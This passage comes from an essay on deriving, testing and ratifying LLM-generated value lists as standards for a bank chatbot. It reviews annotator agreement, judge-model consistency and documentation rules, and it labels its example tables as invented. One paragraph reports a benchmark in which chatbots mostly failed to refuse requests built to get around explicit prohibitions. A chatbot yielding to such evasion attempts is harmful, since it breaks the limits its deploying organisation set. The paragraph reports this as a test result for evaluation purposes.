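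Each person first worked alone, reading opinions and adding a value, with a name and keywords, whenever an opinion suggested one. A program chose each new opinion to differ as much as possible from those the group had already seen, and people stopped when further opinions no longer changed their lists. The three members of a group then merged their lists, starting with the most similar pair of values, and wrote a goal to define each value that remained.

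After 52 crowd workers evaluated the results, Liscio and colleagues concluded that the method gave consistent lists no matter who applied it. This is encouraging, but two groups allow only one comparison per topic. The groups also followed a careful shared procedure, so two managers who each wrote a list in an afternoon might agree much less.

Agreement is weaker when people attach values to short texts. For *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (2026), two people read each of 1,000 Russian texts and chose its main value from the ten in Schwartz's theory, with definitions available throughout. They chose the same value 62.4% of the time, for a kappa of 0.58. The study also reports that at least one of the two agreed with the models' label for 95% of texts. This is a lenient measure, because individual judgements matched the label 78.1% of the time, and two independent judgements at that rate would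 include at least one match in 95% of cases.

In *Whose Values?* (2025), people labeled social media posts for 19 values, and the average rank correlation between two people's labels was only 0.20. Agreement improved when the researchers averaged several people's labels. For eight of the values, how strongly people held the value helped predict whether they would see it in a post. A team of managers who share the same values could therefore agree with one another partly for that reason, whatever the documents contain.

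Annotators sometimes disagree because they interpret the instructions differently. The annotators for *CIVICS* (2024), a dataset of statements on social issues, first agreed on a common set of labels. But when a statement called for international action against anti-LGBT laws, two of them labelled it only as anti-discrimination, while a third added sexuality equality and gender inclusivity. Some annotators had labelled only what matched particular words, while others had included everything relevant. The Jaccard index between the shorter and longer answers is 1/3, although all three annotators chose anti-discrimination.

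These labelling tasks are narrower than describing an organisation, so their figures can't serve as a pass mark for value lists. The bank could get its own pass mark by asking two small teams of employees to derive lists independently from the same documents, then comparing the lists using the matching rule it uses for the model. If the teams had a Jaccard index of 0.45 and the model's runs had 0.60, the model would be more repeatable than the teams, but not necessarily more accurate.

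### Adopting a list as a standard

When the bank adopts a list as a standard for its chatbot, it decides how the chatbot should behave. That can be a good decision even if few employees thought in those terms before, because a standard doesn't have to measure anything.

The main objection is that the choice of list is arbitrary. Suppose one run includes Innovation and the next includes Privacy instead. If the bank adopts the first list, its chatbot may use customers' data in ways the second would have forbidden, only because of which run the bank happened to use. Predictive accuracy may not be enough to choose between the lists, as in the earlier case of two models that wrote very different constitutions but predicted people's choices equally well.

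Defenders of generated lists can reply that many accepted standards are arbitrary in this sense. A committee that wrote a code of conduct last year would probably write a different one if it started again, yet the code still applies. Its authority comes from the board that adopted it, and employees can rely on it because the text doesn't change from day to day. By the same argument, once people authorized to speak for the bank have ratified a generated list and frozen its text, it no longer matters whether the model could produce it again.

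The board's ratification is a good answer to the complaint about where the list came from, but it depends on how the board ratified it. Somebody could generate many lists and show the board only a favourite. If a model includes Privacy in 80% of its lists, a product manager who would prefer a list without it has an 89% chance of getting at least one in ten runs (1 − 0.8¹⁰). A board that sees only this list may believe it is approving the model's reading of the documents, when it is approving the manager's preference. Choosing between lists is legitimate if the board knows about the others, so the bank needs to tell the board how many lists it generated, who chose between them and why.

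A board might also approve any sensible list it is shown. Its approval would give the list authority but would not be evidence that this list suits the bank better than another. To make a real choice, board members need to see at least one serious alternative and have the power to change or reject the proposed list.

Ratification by managers also leaves out customers and most employees. Smart and colleagues warn that as researchers replace human annotators with synthetic data and model judges, they may remove other ways for people to contest an AI system's values. If one model writes the bank's list, another labels the training examples and a third grades the chatbot, ratification may be the only step where a person can object. It would be sensible to publish the draft inside the bank first and record any objections.

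A fixed list of value names still leaves the standard open to interpretation. Clifford and colleagues argue that a list of principles isn't yet a decision rule, because it doesn't settle which principle takes priority when two conflict. They tested this by keeping the principles the same and changing the method for turning them into a verdict. On average, a language model that read the whole list agreed with a simple majority vote across the principles on only 73% of comparisons. Rewriting weak principles raised agreement to 78%. If a bank ratifies five names without definitions or a rule for conflicts, many decisions will therefore depend on which model applies the list.

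Firm prohibitions don't belong in a value list. *COMPASS* (2026) tests chatbots against an organisation's explicit lists of what they may and may not do, in eight simulated industry settings. Seven models handled more than 95% of legitimate requests correctly but refused only 13% to 40% of requests designed to get around a prohibition. If models often fail to enforce an explicit ban, the bank shouldn't expect them to enforce one that is only implied by the word Confidentiality. It should write and test firm prohibitions separately.

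### PROTECT's survey and dataset

The evidence for a list can be weak even when managers approve of it, as with PROTECT, a list of 21 workplace values that Mittal and colleagues generated with GPT-4. They surveyed managers and leaders responsible for establishing organisational values. Of these, 93% considered all 21 values important, 93% called the list complete, and 86% found no redundancy. All were at least "mostly confident" in its accuracy.

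The paper doesn't give the number of respondents. There could have been as few as 14, since 13 of 14 rounds to 93% and 12 of 14 rounds to the reported 86%, but larger groups could produce the same percentages. With 14 respondents, the 7% who dissented would be one person, and the 95% confidence interval for approval would run from 69% to 99%.

A larger problem is that the paper reports no alternative list, so we don't know whether the same managers would also have called a list from a second pass, or the same list without Resilience, complete. Some respondents did think of missing values, such as "Gratitude".

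A better survey would randomly give each manager one of three lists: the original, a list from another pass, or the original with two values removed. If about 93% called each list complete, the question would fail to distinguish a good list from a poor one. Respondents in the actual survey also didn't ratify the list, since they were assessing a general taxonomy and not adopting it for their own companies.

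Mittal and colleagues then used the list to build a dataset of 18,200 workplace scenarios. They had GPT-4 create the scenarios from examples in BeaverTails, one of the seeds for the list. Each scenario has one answer that complies with the relevant values and one that violates them.

The list influenced which scenarios GPT-4 wrote. The researchers divided the 21 values into six subgroups, and for each batch of 20 scenarios a program picked one value from every subgroup for GPT-4 to emphasise. In a subgroup of five values, the program would pick each value for about a fifth of the batches. If the clustering had merged two of those values, the program would have picked each of the resulting four for about a quarter. A small change in the clustering could therefore have changed the subject matter of thousands of scenarios.

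Three models labelled each answer with values from the list, and the majority decided the final labels. The table shows how well pairs of labellers agreed, measured by weighted kappa.

| Labellers | Complying answers | Violating answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| GPT-3.5 and Phi-3 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| GPT-4 and Phi-3 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| Two people (50 scenarios) | 0.56 | 0.50 |

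Mittal and colleagues kept only scenarios on which the three models had a positive kappa. If they calculated the published figures after this step, those figures overstate how well the models agreed on the original set of scenarios.

The two people agreed better with the dataset (0.54 to 0.70) than with each other. This may be because a majority of three labellers is less erratic than one person, or because the two people had seen the existing labels. The paper says they checked whether values were "correctly labeled", which leaves it unclear whether they saw those labels.

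None of these figures can show that the list is right, because labellers who choose from 21 values can't report that an answer is about customer service if no value covers it. GPT-4o's accuracy of about 92% in identifying values on the dataset is also less impressive than it looks, because a program that never assigns any value would score 81% on an answer to which four of the 21 values apply.

The researchers acknowledge that the scenarios are synthetic and may not reflect the complexity of real ones, that people checked only a small sample, and that they did no systematic sensitivity analysis of individual values. The last limitation matters most for anyone who wants to use the list as a standard, because a sensitivity analysis would show whether the instability has practical consequences. For example, Privacy and Confidentiality appear together on both answers to a scenario about giving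 out an executive's contact details. Merging the two would remove a label, but the answer that discloses the phone number would still be a violation.

### Judging the same cases under two lists

The bank can test the practical difference between two lists by having a model judge the same chatbot answers under each and counting the verdicts that change. Some verdicts will change even when the judge sees the same list twice, so the bank has to subtract that rate, as in the penalty for switching search products. If D(A, B) is the share of verdict pairs that differ when the judge uses list A once and list B once, then

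excess = D(A, B) − ½[D(A, A) + D(B, B)].

For a single case, let *a* and *b* be the probabilities that the judge finds a violation under lists A and B. Before averaging, the case adds (*a* − *b*)² to the excess. A case that moves from certain approval to certain rejection adds 1, while one that moves from 50% to 80% adds 0.09, so the measure mostly reflects clear reversals.

Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, ran a similar test on safety policies. They gave judge models records of AI agents' actions and changed only the policy the judges applied. In some rewrites they kept the policy's meaning, which three annotators confirmed, and in others they deliberately made a strict policy lenient.

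For three of the four small judge models, the rewrites that kept the meaning changed 3.5% to 7.6% of verdicts beyond the rerun rate. Moving the exceptions to the front of the policy changed 9.1% for DeepSeek-V3.2, and altering only the syntax changed 10.4% for Gemini 3 Flash. The paper's summary gives 9.1% as the maximum, but its results include the 10.4% figure. The fourth model, GPT-5.4-mini, changed 7% to 9% of its verdicts for each kind of rewrite, but it also changed 6.8% when rerun on an identical prompt, so the average excess was only 1.1%.

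Switching from a strict to a lenient policy changed 32% to 71% of verdicts, almost always in the expected direction. Weng and colleagues' own figures show that judges react much more strongly to meaningful changes than to meaningless ones, although the paper concludes that they react to both "with comparable strength". A larger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed no excess verdict changes for rewrites that kept the meaning. If value lists A and B differ on only 5% of verdicts, the cause could be the values or merely the wording, so the bank also needs to test a reworded version of list A that means the same thing.

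List length can also affect how strictly a model applies each rule. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) asked six models to judge 500 conversations against 57 rules simplified from OpenAI's published specification for its models. The models were usually more lenient on each rule when given all the rules together than when given that rule alone. In one conversation, a chatbot told a parent that melatonin was generally safe for a ten-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when given only the rule against regulated advice, but none when it judged all the rules together.

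Liao and colleagues counted a judge as inconsistent if its verdict on the full set of rules differed from the verdict implied by its separate judgements. The rate of inconsistency rose from roughly 10–30% with two rules to 40–80% with all 57. Part of this rise could come from errors accumulating across the separate judgements. If a judge wrongly reports a violation 2% of the time on each rule, it will wrongly report at least one in 4% of cases with two rules and 68% with 57. Accumulation doesn't explain the leniency on individual rules, which the researchers measured directly, but it does mean that a verdict based on separate judgements also becomes less reliable as the list gets longer.

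If list A has five values and list B has fifteen, some verdicts may change just because B is longer. The simplest precaution is to compare lists of the same length. Where that isn't possible, the bank can shorten the longer list in several ways and see whether the changed verdicts depend on which values it removes.

**An example.** The bank has two lists from its first experiment. List A has Innovation and Integrity where list B has Privacy and Honesty, and both also contain Accountability, Transparency and Respect. It collects 200 chatbot answers and has a model judge each one three times under each list, and three times under a reworded list A. The invented results are:

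| Comparison | Verdict pairs that differ |
| --- | --- |
| List A with itself | 4% |
| List B with itself | 6% |
| List A with its reworded version | 6% |
| List A with list B | 17% |

The excess for the two lists is 17 − ½(4 + 6) = 12 percentage points. If repeated verdicts under the reworded list differ 4% of the time, as they do under list A, the excess for rewording is only 2 points. The difference in verdicts between the two lists therefore comes mostly from the values rather than the wording. To find out which values are responsible, the bank takes the majority of the three verdicts under each list and counts the changes by subject.

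| Subject of the answer | Answers | Changed verdicts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fees and charges | 80 | 2 |
| Use of customer data | 40 | 19 |
| Complaints | 50 | 3 |
| New products | 30 | 2 |

Nearly half the verdicts on customer data change between the two lists, compared with 4% of the others, and that 4% could be mostly chance. In a typical changed case, the chatbot looked through a customer's spending without asking permission so that it could recommend a savings account. The judge accepted this under list A and rejected it under list B. The board can now decide whether it wants the chatbot to do this, which is much easier than deciding whether Innovation or Privacy is the bank's truer value.

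The overall percentage depends on which cases are chosen. Customer data makes up a fifth of this sample, but if it came up in only 2% of real conversations, about 5% of real verdicts would change. Easy cases can hide differences altogether. One of the violating answers in PROTECT's dataset recommends falsifying sales figures, which almost any list of corporate values would condemn. GPT-4o could distinguish the complying answers from the violating ones 98.75% of the time. The bank should therefore include borderline cases and report them separately from a sample of ordinary conversations.

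It should also decide in advance how large a difference matters. Weng and colleagues set their threshold at five percentage points, but the seriousness of the changes matters as well as their frequency, since one changed verdict about reporting suspected fraud may be more important than twenty about politeness.

The bank should run the test with the judge model it will use, because in the policy study the verdicts that changed for one judge were mostly different from those that changed for another, with a Jaccard index below 0.20 for every pair of judges. The test covers only judging. If the bank plans to train a chatbot on the list, two lists that give the same verdicts could still produce different behaviour, and the bank would have to train a small model on each to find out.

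### What documentation rules require

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep technical documentation that includes the main design choices and the reasons for them, what the system is designed to optimise for, how the provider obtained and labelled its data, and the test results. The rules would cover a bank's system for assessing people's creditworthiness, and a value list that shaped it would probably belong in the documentation. A chatbot that only explains fees would usually fall outside these duties.

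The voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the American standards agency, advises organisations to document a system's purpose, requirements and risks, and how they test it. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, calls for a documented AI policy, objectives and records of how the organisation develops and operates its systems.

None of the three rules appears to require an organisation to show that it could derive the same values again. A bank with good records of an unstable list could satisfy all three on this point. An auditor who relied only on these rules might never ask how many lists the bank had generated.

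The engineering standard IEEE 7000 deals more directly with values. According to the OECD's catalogue of AI policies (2026), it sets out processes for eliciting and prioritising ethical values with stakeholders, and for tracing them through a system's design. A value can be traceable without being reproducible. The bank could trace Privacy to a page in its code of conduct, a board decision and a set of test cases, even if the model would include Privacy in only six lists out of ten.

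### A decision procedure

1. **State the use before generating anything.** Write one sentence that says whether the list is a draft, a measurement or a standard. If its use later changes, go through the relevant steps again.
2. **For a draft, show the variety.** Generate lists with several wordings and models, and give managers the contested values as well as the core. No minimum level of agreement is necessary.
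3. **For a measurement, find independent evidence.** Define which kind of values the list should measure, estimate reliability across several organisations, and compare the results with a survey or past decisions. If this is too expensive, describe the list only as what a named model wrote from certain documents.
4. **For a standard, compare verdicts under rival lists.** If few verdicts change beyond the rerun rate, and none of the changes is serious, any of the lists is acceptable on this evidence. If many change, take the changed cases to the board.
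5. **Ratify the full text.** The board should approve the names, definitions and order, together with a rule for conflicts. It should see the rival lists and any objections from staff.
6. **Freeze the text and set a review date.** When the bank replaces its judge model, it should repeat the verdict test with the same list. Generating a new list at that point would mix changes in the model with changes in the bank.

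The record should include the saved runs and settings described earlier, plus the decisions that people made afterwards. For the example bank, it might look like this:

| Item | Invented entry |
| --- | --- |
| Use | Standard for judging the customer chatbot |
| Attempts | 60 lists from three models, all saved |
| Selection | Compliance team chose two finalists and gave written reasons |
| Source of each value | Privacy: code of conduct, section 4, and the board's decision on customer data |
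| Verdict test | 200 answers, 12-point excess, 19 of 26 changes about customer data |
| Ratification | Board approved list B by 7 votes to 2, with both finalists and 14 staff comments before it |
| Text in force | Version 1.0, with definitions, and Privacy above all others in conflicts about data |
| Judge | Exact model version, full prompt, three runs per answer, date of test |
| Failed outputs | 3 unreadable verdicts, rerun once and then counted as changed |
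| Review | In 12 months, or when the judge or the code of conduct changes |

The entries for the judge partly follow the "Judge Card" that Weng and colleagues propose, which lists the model version, audit date, number of reruns and method of reading the verdicts. The treatment of failed outputs can change the result. Gemini 3 Flash returned many verdicts that the researchers' program couldn't read. Rewording the policy changed 7.6% of its verdicts beyond the rerun rate when the researchers excluded the unreadable ones, and 26.6% when they counted each of those as a change.
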